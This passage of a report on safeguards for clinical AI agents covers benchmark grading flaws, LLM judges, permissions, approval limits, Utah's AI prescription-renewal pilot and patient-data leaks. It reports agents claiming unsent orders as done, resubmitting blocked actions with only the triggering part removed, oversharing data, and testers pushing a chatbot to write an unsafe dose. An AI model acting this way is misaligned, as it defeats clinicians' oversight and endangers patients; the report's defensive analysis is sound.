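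The different addresses matter because MedAgentBench never sends an agent's orders to its record server. Jiang and colleagues attribute this choice to the 90 seconds the simulated system takes to start. Instead, the agent receives a success message if the software can read the order. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent the same test request to the server at two of the addresses that agents had used. The server created the request at one address and rejected it at the other, but in the benchmark an agent would have seen a success message both times.

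Models therefore earned high scores on MedAgentBench for orders that no server had processed. The best model in the original study scored 69.67%. A later version of the agent software, described in *Medmarks* (2026), added calculation tools and a memory of past failures. Bellibatlu and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 reached 91% with this version.

The rates in the table apply only to these two small models, which the researchers had compressed to run on an ordinary computer. They say a leading model might show none of this variation. No task passed all five runs with orders that differed in clinical content, so the study shows agents failing in different ways but not succeeding in different ways. Setting the temperature to zero made the models' answers identical on the researchers' own computer, but not always when the server was handling other requests at the same time.

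A hospital should run each test case at least five times and compare the patient, drug, dose, unit, route and destination of every order. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend reporting the percentage of pairs of runs that disagree, because it doesn't rise just because there are more runs. If one of five runs orders 80 mEq and the other four order 40 mEq, four of the ten pairs disagree, or 40%. Llama's average at the higher temperature was 78%.

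### Whether LLM judges catch unsafe actions

A second LLM can check an agent's work before or after it acts. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, November 2026) examines what such judges miss. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs of MedAgentBench tasks and made 416 copies, each with one planted fault. Six open models judged both the correct and the faulty runs. Ghafouri also tested the benchmark's grader and a rule-based checker that could read the full record. The table gives the share of faults each method caught when the judges saw the whole run.

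| Planted fault | Cases | Majority of judges | Rule-based checker | Benchmark's grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Order that goes against the test result | 60 | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| Reported value contradicts the record | 60 | 35% | 70% | 100% |
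| Action reported as done but never sent | 60 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All faults | 416 | 87% | 71% | 91% |

The judges and the rules missed different faults, and together they caught 97%. The grader did well partly because it had the reference answers, which a hospital doesn't have for live patients. It accepted every run that skipped the laboratory check, because the final order was still correct. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and Xue, 2026) found a related problem in tests of 16 agent systems, where up to one in five correct verdicts rested on an investigation that the case prohibited.

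False values were the hardest fault for the judges. Ghafouri read 40 of their "safe" verdicts, and in nine the judge had detected that the value contradicted the record but still passed the run. Medical training didn't help either, since MedGemma missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses and no other judge missed any.

Judges given only the final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs and about the same share of the faulty ones, so their warnings didn't distinguish between the two. When given the tool calls and the server's replies, they flagged about 7% of the correct runs and most of the faulty ones. Adding the agent's reasoning didn't help overall and made false values harder to catch. A hospital should therefore give a judge the server's replies and leave out the agent's reasoning.

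As with the citation checker, most warnings would be false if faults were rare. If one run in 100 had a fault, only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct. The study also can't measure how often the rules would raise false alarms, because Ghafouri selected correct runs that had already passed those rules. The faults may also be easier to spot than an agent's own mistakes, because software inserted them one at a time.

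### Limiting access

Goh and colleagues propose four layers of protection around a clinical LLM, each meant to work if another fails. The software first identifies the user and limits how often requests can arrive. It then screens the input. When the LLM makes a tool call, the software checks that the hospital permits that action. A clinician must approve high-impact actions, such as changing a record or making a referral, before the software carries them out. IT security staff would manage logins, limits and logs, while developers and the hospital's clinical governance committee would set the permissions. The researchers say the framework still needs testing in real hospitals.

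A limit on requests would stop a faulty loop in the potassium agent from creating hundreds of orders. The permission check would block an order for morphine but not one for 40 mg of potassium, because the agent is allowed to order potassium. Permissions limit which mistakes the agent can make, and other checks have to catch the ones that remain possible.

**Read-only access** prevents an assistant from changing the record. The assistant can still report the wrong patient's result or suggest the wrong dose, but a person has to enter any order. Read-only access is enough for an assistant that answers questions or prepares summaries.

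Limiting the assistant to **draft orders** prevents a wrong order from reaching the pharmacy before someone has seen it. The software, not the assistant, should set the status to "draft" and reject any call from the assistant to create an active order. A clinician can still sign a wrong draft, and duplicate drafts can build up.

Under **least privilege**, the potassium agent could only read one patient's identity, blood results, medicines and allergies, and draft orders for one kind of supplement and one kind of blood test. It would need about six tools, none of them for sending messages or booking appointments. The hospital could also restrict the supplement orders to tablets, because a mistake with potassium given by infusion or injection leaves less time for correction. *Evaluating the Severity of Reported Potassium-Related Errors* examined 440 reported potassium incidents in critical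 care, and 421 of them involved infusion or injection. Critical care uses a lot of potassium in those forms, so the count doesn't measure relative risk.

The software should also restrict the agent to one patient. When a doctor starts the agent from an open chart, the software can insert that patient's identifier into every call and refuse any other. The LLM then can't enter the wrong record number, although the doctor may still have opened the wrong chart. Giving the agent one task at a time should also help. In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* (Klang, Omar and colleagues, 2026), a single agent's accuracy fell from 73.1% with five tasks in a batch to 16.6% with 80. When each task had its own agent, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 65.3%.

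The narrowest design gives the LLM a tool that does only one job, such as proposing a potassium supplement. The software supplies the drug code, unit, status and server address, so the LLM can't get them wrong. But the hospital has to build and maintain a tool for each task, and a mistake in a tool would affect every patient in the same way.

### Fixed rules and automated checkers

Fixed rules check the content of a permitted call. Each unsafe call in the potassium example has a rule that would stop it.

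| Rule | What it stops |
|---|---|
| The identifier must match the open chart | An order for the wrong patient |
| The software looks up the newest final result and rejects it if it is too old | A dose based on an old result |
| The software calculates the dose in mEq and applies an upper limit | A wrong unit or a tenfold error |
| The allergy search must return either an allergy or an explicit entry for "no known allergies" | An order based on a failed search |
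| The patient must have no other current or draft potassium order | A duplicate order |
| The task can't close until the server holds the request for a repeat test | A test that exists only in the note |

The allergy rule treats an empty list as an unanswered question, so a clinician has to ask the patient. The rule must also compare any recorded allergy with the ingredients of the chosen tablet. If the hospital's records often lack an explicit allergy entry, the rule will block many safe orders until staff fill in the gaps.

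A hospital's existing record system may not apply such rules. In *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a survey of Swiss doctors, some described systems that didn't recognise duplicate orders or that allowed dangerously high doses for newborns. Electronic ordering can also make some errors more common. *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system* found 1.45 duplicate-treatment errors per 100 children's medication orders on paper, and 2.31 per 100 one year after the switch to electronic ordering. Testers should send each unsafe call to a copy of the record system and see whether it gets through.

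Rules work less well when the mistake comes from a plausible document. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) had six agents write radiology summaries, drafts for cancer meetings and follow-up records for 48 invented cases. Most cases also had a version with a misleading document, such as a transfer letter that named the wrong side of the body. They counted a false entry as a serious error if it could have immediately affected the patient's care.

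With permissions alone, 19.4% of runs contained a serious error. Adding 11 fixed rules lowered this to 16.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding an LLM checker as well lowered it to 13.2%. The choice of agent mattered more, since the rate with permissions alone ranged from 7.3% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 27.1% for GLM-5.3.

These results are much less encouraging than the 97% in Ghafouri's study, probably because the mistakes were different. A planted overdose conflicts with the dosing instruction, so a rule or a judge can catch it. But a summary that repeats the wrong side from a transfer letter agrees with its source, and the rules in the radiology study, like provenance checks, couldn't be used to check whether the source was true. A stronger LLM checker, tested with two of the agents, didn't reduce errors further.

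The checks also blocked many correct actions. With both the rules and the LLM checker, only 191 of 595 blocks (32%) were justified. The agents could revise a blocked action, so they completed about as many tasks as before. But in 41 of the 170 runs with at least one justified block, a serious error remained. In some of these, the agent had removed only the part that triggered the rule and resubmitted the rest. A hospital could send a task to a person after the second block instead of letting the agent keep trying.

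### How many approvals a clinician can review

A clinician who notices one of these mistakes can stop it at the approval gate. The screen should show the patient's name, the potassium result with its time, the proposed dose, other potassium orders and the result of the allergy search. The software should take these details from the record rather than from the agent's summary, which may repeat the agent's mistake. The approval should apply only to the order on the screen, and any later change to that order should require a new approval.

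There doesn't seem to be a measured limit on how many approvals a clinician can review with care, but time sets an upper bound:

number of approvals = time available / time per careful review

If checking a potassium order against the chart takes two minutes, a doctor with 30 minutes can review 15. If the agent proposes 60, the doctor has to find two hours or spend 30 seconds on each. Complex plans take much longer. Doctors checking tasks for PhysicianBench needed about 20 minutes for each one. They were reviewing test materials rather than live orders, but the work was similar because they compared a plan with a patient's record. At these rates, a clinician who did nothing else could review about 30 simple orders or three full plans an hour.

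If most approval requests are routine, clinicians may stop reading them carefully even when they have time. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) note in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* that numerous studies have found that clinicians often override alerts in prescribing systems. In the radiology study, the rules and the LLM checker together produced 595 blocks in 546 runs. If every block had gone to a doctor, doctors would have done more than one review per task on average, and two out of three reviews would have been unnecessary.

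A hospital can use a test system to measure how many draft orders its clinicians can review reliably. Staff add known mistakes to queues of different lengths and give clinicians the same amount of time to review each queue. If clinicians catch 19 of 20 mistakes when reviewing 15 orders per half hour but only 12 of 20 when reviewing 40, the hospital should set the cap nearer to 15. Once a queue reaches the cap, the software should hold further proposals or pass them to another clinician, and should never approve them automatically when time runs out.

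The hospital can also require human approval only for the actions that need it. A request for a routine blood test is easy to cancel and rarely dangerous, so fixed rules may be enough. A potassium order needs a person's approval, at least until the hospital has evidence from its own use of the assistant. Even Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals extends the system's authority in stages.

### Logs and reversal

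The log should contain the assistant's inputs, outputs and tool calls, the server's replies, the rules that ran, the name of the person who approved each action and the model version. It should also include blocked calls, because they show what the assistant would have done without the checks. The server's replies are essential because a log of the assistant's messages alone might include an order without showing that the server had rejected it.

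In Eminovic and colleagues' study, 55% of the serious errors arose when the agent reported its task as complete. The software can instead generate that report from the data on the server. For the potassium patient, the report would list one draft order and one blood test, or show that the test was missing.

Checking the record after each order also helps to prevent duplicates. Zhan and colleagues' MedGuard software does this, and in their main test it prevented duplicates after every lost reply. But when the server had saved an order and didn't yet show it, all four models they tested failed in all 60 cases. Some models also made more unsafe changes overall with MedGuard than without it. A more direct safeguard is to give each intended order a unique code and have the server refuse a second order with the same code.

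To reverse a mistake, staff need a list of everything the agent has created and a way to cancel it. They should mark a wrong order as cancelled or entered in error rather than delete it, so that others can see what happened. They also need a switch that withdraws the agent's access at once, and they should practise using it. A short delay before an approved order reaches the pharmacy gives the clinician time to notice a mistake. If a patient has already swallowed tablets that affect potassium, cancelling the order no longer helps, and staff have to check her potassium and heart rhythm and treat her if necessary.

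## Extending an assistant's authority in stages

A hospital that starts an assistant on draft orders has to decide when, if ever, to let it act without approval. Utah is making a similar decision in stages. In January 2026, it let Doctronic, a US company with a medical chatbot and a telehealth service, begin using AI to renew residents' prescriptions. At first, a physician must approve every renewal. If the results are good enough, the checks become lighter in two further steps, until the software sends most renewals to the pharmacy by itself.

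### What the agreement allows

Utah's AI office, the state's licensing division and Doctronic signed their contract in October 2025. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) runs for 12 months from signing and can be extended once, by up to a year. As long as Doctronic keeps to the terms, the licensing division will not enforce the rules on unlicensed practice against the software's prescription renewals, but patients keep their right to sue.

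The contract lists 192 drugs, including apixaban and ramipril from the earlier examples. It excludes controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. The software can use a five-step process to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a drug or change a dose.

1. The patient opens an account, and an outside company confirms the patient's identity.
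2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software reads the name, drug and dose.
3. The software looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national pharmacy network. If it finds a newer one with a different dose or schedule, a physician takes over.
4. The chatbot asks what the drug is for, how well it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and blood tests.
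5. The software either recommends the renewal or passes the case to a physician licensed in Utah.

Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it to a physician. In Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), a reporter tried to renew a normally eligible drug, but the service refused and offered a video call with a doctor.

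| Phase | Patients | Physician review under the contract |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the renewal |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month, and a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

Press accounts of the first phase differ from the contract. Fortune (2026), which interviewed the company's founders, reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each medication category, and Axios repeated a similar figure from Politico. The contract requires review for 250 patients in total. The drug list has nine categories, so the press figure would mean 2,250 reviews.

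Doctronic must send the state a monthly report on how many renewals the software accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed, and what users complained about. It must also report any harm it learns of from a renewal. The contract sets no deadline for reporting harm and no minimum results for moving to the next phase.

### The first results

In May 2026, Utah published results for the first five months of its pilot. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second physician then reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the first or second physician approved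 97% of the recommended renewals.

The software passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, for reasons such as complications or the need for new blood tests. Physicians thought it had been too cautious in 31% of these cases. For 1,000 requests, these percentages give the following numbers.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal, and the first physician agreed | 655 |
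| Software recommended renewal, and only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| Software recommended renewal, and neither physician agreed | 22 |
| Software passed the case on, and the physician thought this appropriate | 193 |
| Software passed the case on, and the physician thought this too cautious | 87 |

Neither account gives the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The number matters because an agreement rate of 91% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 84% to 95% if physicians had reviewed 100 recommendations, and about 89% to 93% if they had reviewed 1,000.

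The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has since begun an independent review. Second physicians looked at only the cases the first had questioned, so their review could only raise the approval rate, which ended at 97%. If they had also checked the approved cases and questioned 9% of them, both physicians would have approved about 83% of the recommendations.

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious incidents, according to its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The page adds that Doctronic had analysed the disagreements and rated their risk as none, minor, or minor to moderate. But a physician had approved every renewal that reached a pharmacy, so the absence of incidents reflects the software and the physician together and is only weak evidence of how the software would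 do alone.

Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one about seven months after its launch. Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that in July the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon.

### What 250 reviews can establish

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious error. By the formula for sizing an audit of scribe notes, the highest error rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

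1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 0.012

or about 1.2%. At that rate, 10,000 unsupervised renewals would include 120 serious errors. A system that made a serious error in one renewal out of 200 would still have a 29% chance of getting through 250 reviews without one. If the next 1,000 reviews were clean as well, the limit would fall to about 0.24%.

If the reviewers notice only half of the serious errors, 250 clean reviews put the upper limit on the serious error rate at about 2.4%. The limits also apply only to the mix of patients and drugs that the physicians reviewed. Five of the 192 drugs, including apixaban and aspirin, are in the category for preventing clots. If requests were spread evenly over the list, only six or seven of the first 250 would involve one of these drugs. Seven clean reviews are compatible with an error rate of up to 35%. Real requests won't be spread evenly, but 250 clean reviews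 overall are weak evidence about any one group of drugs. The company's version, with 250 reviews in each category, would be a much better test.

### Whether agreement measures safety

The woman in the discharge example could use this service to renew her ramipril, which the hospital stopped. The old bottle is still in her cupboard, and the prescription may still look active in the pharmacy network. The chatbot asks about recent illnesses. If she mentions her hospital stay, the software should pass her case to a physician. If she forgets, or thinks the pneumonia has nothing to do with her blood pressure, the software may recommend the renewal. A reviewing physician who sees only what the chatbot gathered would probably agree, so the case would count as a success.

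In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges this gap. It notes that a full health record can show that a doctor has stopped a drug that still looks active in the pharmacy data. The record can also contain recent kidney tests, a new pregnancy or an allergy that the patient never mentioned. The published agreement rate measures how often physicians approve of the software's conclusion "based on the information the AI had gathered", in Fierce Healthcare's words, so it doesn't account for information the software failed to gather.

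Reviewers may also agree too readily. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, warned the state's medical board about automation bias and argued that agreement rates alone do not establish safety. In the NHS medicine study, seeing the system's output probably swayed the clinician's judgement. Doctronic's reviewers also have their employer's interest in the result to contend with.

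A disagreement is also weak evidence of danger. In most of the questioned cases, the second physician sided with the software. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that physicians agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with one another. Some of the 9% may therefore reflect ordinary differences in caution, and a physician who renews without asking for a blood test could be the one who is wrong.

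Doctronic told Fortune that its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. This is the company's best-known figure, and according to the proposal attached to the contract, it comes from a study of 500 urgent-care video visits by the company's own staff. The treatment plans matched in 99.2% of those visits and the leading diagnosis in 81%. The figure doesn't measure how well the system handles renewals, because choosing a treatment for a new sore throat is a different decision from renewing a blood thinner for someone whose kidney function may have worsened.

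A better test would give outside physicians the full records of a random sample of patients and ask for their decisions before they see the software's. Testers could add scripted patients with a known reason not to renew, some of whom mention it only if the chatbot asks directly. Researchers would also need to follow real patients for at least as long as the renewal lasts. The American College of Physicians asks for independent evidence on missed problems, medication errors, wrong approvals and denials, and differences between groups of patients.

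### The dispute with the medical board

In an April 2026 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The signatories objected that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They also argued that every refill requires a new clinical judgement, because a patient who keeps renewing a drug without one may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told Perrone that blood thinners can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

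The state refused the next day to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that a physician was reviewing every renewal. It added that officials could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks, and it invited the board to examine the data. This is a good argument against suspending phase one, but it doesn't settle the board's main worry, which was whether the software should later act alone. The contract also contains no numerical benchmarks for judging the software.

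On 21 May, the Utah Medical Board ratified its letter unanimously and voted to meet the AI office (*Meeting Minutes*, 2026). The two have since formed a working group.

Doctronic argues for its renewal service by pointing to patients who can't get their medicines. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicines as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from obstacles such as running out of refills or being unable to afford the drug. A renewal service could remove only some of those obstacles. But delay also has risks, and the policy memo cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. After three months, the AI office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

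State officials also compare the pilot with ordinary practice, where a covering doctor may approve a queue of refills with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill from their own records. The memo acknowledges that these comparisons aren't a complete defence, since a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine one. It adds that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot targets.

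They therefore considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record or arrange a free video visit. They instead recommended requiring it only to offer these options and record why a patient declines. One reason was that the drug list already excluded the drugs for which a full record matters most. Yet in the same memo they proposed extra checks for several drugs still on the list.

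| Drug | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Flecainide and similar drugs for irregular heartbeats | Remove from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel | Ask about bleeding, interacting drugs and procedures before every renewal, and send any "yes" to a physician; require current laboratory results, a physician visit at about day 90 and a review twice a year after that |
| Prednisone and methylprednisolone | Never renew a short course automatically; for long-term prednisone, require a physician visit at day 60 and then every three months |
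| Chlorthalidone | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90 |

The blood-test requirements seem right, because an interview can't reveal a fall in kidney function that the patient doesn't know about. According to the state's slides, one drug was removed and the process for certain others was clarified.

Liability was also in dispute. Doctronic told Fortune that it has malpractice insurance covering the AI, but its terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The AI office proposed deleting the denial and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. According to the slides, the terms have since changed to clarify liability.

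Outside testers got Doctronic's public chatbot to accept false guidance and write an unsafe dose into a note for a doctor. The AI office replied that the renewal system has separate limits that block controlled substances and make harm to typical users unlikely. The rule against changing doses should also help, but testers would need to attack the renewal system itself to find out how well the limits work.

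Utah widened the programme in October 2026 by approving three more pilots that could eventually work without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). One lets Nolla Health's AI write initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The state announced outside evaluators at the same time (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

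### Rules for advancing, pausing and stopping

A hospital should write its rules before the first case, when nobody has a good result to protect. The following rules draw on the Utah pilot.

| What happens | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| Outside reviewers find no serious error in the required number of cases, and follow-up has ended | Advances that group of drugs by one stage |
| The vendor changes the model, the prompt or the threshold for escalation | Restarts the count |
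| A serious error occurs, agreement falls below the pass mark, or logs are missing | Pauses, and returns to approval before every action |
| The same serious error recurs after a repair, an outsider can alter orders, or the vendor conceals an incident | Stops, and withdraws the assistant's access |

**Advancing** an assistant to the next stage should depend on a numerical threshold. For a later pilot with the company Legion Health, the Utah Department of Commerce requires that physicians agree with the assistant on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. That allows four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both fall short. Serious errors need a separate limit, because an assistant with 246 agreements and four fatal mistakes would still pass the first stage.

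The hospital should set that limit for each group of drugs. It might accept an upper limit of 1% for allergy tablets but require 0.1% for anticoagulants, which would take about 3,000 reviews with no errors. If it will never see that many cases, it should keep requiring a physician's approval for those drugs permanently. It should also wait for patients' outcomes before extending the assistant's authority, because a 90-day renewal approved today could cause a bleed in two months.

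Restarting the count of reviews when the system changes guards against gradual expansion. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians found many escalations too cautious. That change may be justified, but the earlier reviews would then apply to a different version of the system. According to TechTarget, Stanford health policy scholar Michelle Mello warns that vendors may make significant changes after approval with less scrutiny than they faced at the start.

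Pausing the assistant's renewals has to be routine. Even if only one renewal in 1,000 contains a serious error, a run of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one. If every pause looks like a failure, staff will be reluctant to call one. A physician also has to take over the waiting renewals straight away, or the pause will interrupt patients' treatment.

Checking only a small sample of renewals may delay the discovery of errors that should trigger a pause. Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 renewals a month and a fault raises the rate of serious errors to 1%. A 5% monthly sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten errors, and a 10% sample has about a 65% chance. Reviewers should therefore continue to check every renewal of the most dangerous drugs, and sample the rest.

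A single person should be able to stop the assistant. Utah's AI office can end the Doctronic agreement at any time and for any reason, and a hospital's contract should give it the same right. The clinician on duty should be able to switch off the assistant's access, and a committee can decide later whether to restore it.

### Reporting incidents

A vendor can report only the harm it hears about. A patient who bleeds on a renewed anticoagulant goes to an emergency department, where the staff may not know that software renewed the prescription. The hospital should label software-renewed prescriptions in the record and give patients, pharmacists and other clinicians a direct way to report a problem. It should also contact a sample of patients during each renewal period and ask about new symptoms, hospital visits and changes to their medicines.

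The contract should require the vendor to report serious harm, or an error that could have caused it, within a day, and other incidents every month. Each report should give the drug, what the patient told the assistant, what the software looked up, the model version, who reviewed the decision and what happened to the patient. The vendor should report near misses because a physician who stops an unsafe renewal in the first stage has found an error that might go unnoticed in the third.

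Somebody outside the vendor should grade the severity of errors. The monthly figures should include counts of requests, approvals, escalations and reviews as well as percentages, so that readers can tell four errors in 100 cases from four in 10,000. When a fault is discovered, staff should search the logs for other patients with the same drug and the same pattern of answers, and contact them before their next dose if the danger is urgent.

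## Preventing leaks of patient data

An assistant leaks data when it passes a patient's information to someone who shouldn't have it. *MedPriv-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for privacy in medical answers, points out that the same clinical fact may be appropriate for the treating physician to see but not for an unrelated party. To detect leaks, software therefore has to take into account who will read an output and why, as well as search it for names and diagnoses.

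| Route | Example | Who receives the data |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbot | An employee pastes a case summary into a personal account | The chatbot's provider |
| Meeting bot | A transcription tool joins a case discussion and emails the transcript | People on the invitation, and the tool's provider |
| Shared memory | The assistant retrieves a note it saved about another patient | The next patient or clinician |
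| Tool call | An agent puts a diagnosis in an appointment message | The recipient, and whoever runs the messaging service |
| Unprotected storage | A chatbot's server gives out old conversations without a login | Anyone who finds the server |
| Training | A model trained on clinical notes repeats one of them | Anyone who can prompt the model |

Hidden instructions can trigger a leak through memory or a tool, but most of these leaks can also happen without an attacker.

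### A transcription bot at hospital rounds

On 23 September 2024, physicians at an Ontario hospital held hepatology rounds by video to discuss patients with liver disease. Otter.ai, a commercial transcription tool that the hospital had not approved, joined and recorded the call, then emailed participants a summary and access to the transcript. The main account of the case, the regulator's letter to the hospital (Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool*, 2025), relies on what the hospital reported.

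The Otter.ai account belonged to a physician who had left the hospital in June 2023. He had used his personal email address for the meeting group, against hospital policy, and nobody removed him from the invitation when he left. Scassa explains in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that deactivating his hospital email account therefore didn't stop the invitations. In September 2024 he installed Otter.ai on his own device and gave it access to his calendar, where it found the link to the rounds.

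The transcript covered seven inpatients and included their names, diagnoses and treatment. The email was addressed to 65 people. Many of them had presumably heard the discussion at the meeting, so the clearest improper recipients were the former physician and Otter.ai. The hospital discovered the recording only because the tool emailed the participants. If the tool had sent the transcript only to the account holder, the hospital might never have known.

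Of the 65 people, 53 confirmed that they had deleted the email or never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital told the former physician to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he didn't respond. The hospital reported the breach and wrote to the seven patients on 17 December, 85 days after the meeting, by which time two of them had died.

The commissioner's office issued recommendations rather than orders, and asked for a progress report by 27 January 2026. It recommended that the hospital:

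- ask Otter.ai directly to delete the data, and make such requests the privacy office's job in future;
- delete the email from the 12 leavers' hospital accounts and follow up any copies in outside accounts;
- audit how it removes the access of departing staff, including calendar invitations;
- require a virtual lobby for every meeting about patients, so that the host has to admit each participant;
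- state more clearly that staff must use approved devices for hospital work.

Removing the physician from the invitation would have prevented this breach, and a meeting lobby would have given the host a chance to stop it. The hospital had already set up a firewall to block AI scribe tools on its premises, but that probably wouldn't have helped, because the bot belonged to someone outside the hospital. According to Aird & Berlis' *The Rise of AI Scribes*, the privacy commissioners of Ontario and British Columbia each published non-binding guidance on AI scribes in January 2026.

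### Staff and unapproved chatbots

Several US health organisations disclosed in 2026 that their staff had put patient data into outside AI tools. In the largest of the cases below, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center notified 3,182 patients (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*). *Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients* (2026) lists the data involved. The details for Weill Cornell and Washington State come from a Chinese news report that relays the HIPAA Journal (葉, 2026, *AI工具潛藏醫療隱私危機 美醫療單位員工違規上傳病患資料*). Loma Linda University Health (2026) published its own notice.

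| Organisation | What staff uploaded | Identifying details |
|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins Bayview | A spreadsheet of admissions and treatment | Names, dates, record numbers |
| Weill Cornell Medicine | Clinical information about radiology examinations | Record and examination numbers, but no names |
| Lake Burien, a Washington State mental health facility | Summaries of 12 patients' cases, through a personal ChatGPT account | Names |
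| Loma Linda | A file from an approved research study | Record numbers and dates of birth |

Weill Cornell found the uploads at least 11 weeks after they happened. It reported no sign of misuse, but a hospital can't see what happens to data on another company's computers. At Johns Hopkins, the employee deleted the conversation and the file, and the hospital asked the provider to delete the data too. The provider's terms determine whether it keeps a copy.

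*Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang et al., 2026) analysed free-text answers from 357 physicians about how they used AI. Some used tools such as ChatGPT for second opinions, letters and documentation, or to find knowledge that was hard to get through the usual channels. The survey included only physicians who already used AI, so it can't show how common the practice is. In a HIPAA Journal survey cited by 葉, 40% of hospital staff had seen colleagues use unapproved AI tools and 20% admitted using them.

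The Swedish physicians mostly used personal accounts and private devices, which a block on the hospital's network doesn't affect. Rader and Brownstein (2026), in *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility*, argue that hospitals should offer approved tools quickly and explain openly how they govern them, because banning tools leaves the need unmet. This is plausible, but they don't measure whether offering an approved tool reduces the use of unapproved ones. A hospital could find out by surveying staff anonymously before and after it introduces one.

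Staff also need to know which product the hospital has approved. A US provider generally needs a signed business associate agreement before a company handles patient data on its behalf. Holland & Hart's *AI Chatbots and HIPAA* (2026) advises checking that the agreement covers the product tier in use. An agreement for a company's business product may not cover the free version on a doctor's phone.

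### Memory and outgoing messages

Some assistants save notes from one conversation and retrieve them in another. If the software stores all users' notes together, a search can return another user's entries. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes this fault. Documented clinical cases are hard to find, perhaps because the fault is rare or because nobody has noticed it.

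Goh and colleagues recommend a separate session memory for each logged-in user of a patient chatbot. That isn't enough for a doctor who sees 20 patients a day under one login. The software should also separate the doctor's saved notes by patient and let the LLM access only the notes for the patient whose record is open.

Keeping each user's memory separate doesn't stop an agent from sending data out. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) found that this separation blocked direct requests for another user's data, but a hostile tool could still collect private data from the agent's tool calls. In one restricted test, the attack recovered 47% of the stored records after user actions had triggered it only 20 times.

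Agents also share too much even when no one is attacking them. In an example from *AgentCIScope* (2026), a personnel officer asked an agent running GPT-6 Astra to send a job candidate an update, and the agent disclosed more than it should have. A hospital agent could make the same mistake by giving the reason for a visit in an appointment reminder. The hospital can let the agent send data only to approved destinations, and have software fill in reminders from fixed fields for the date, time and place. The agent could still send the wrong patient's details to an approved destination, so a person should check any free-text message before it is sent.

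### Conversations taken from a live chatbot

In *When RAG Chatbots Expose Their Backend* (2026), Madrid-García and Rujas examined a public chatbot that answered patients' questions about a disease the paper doesn't name. They first used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for weaknesses, then confirmed each finding by hand with an ordinary browser's built-in inspection tools, without needing a login.

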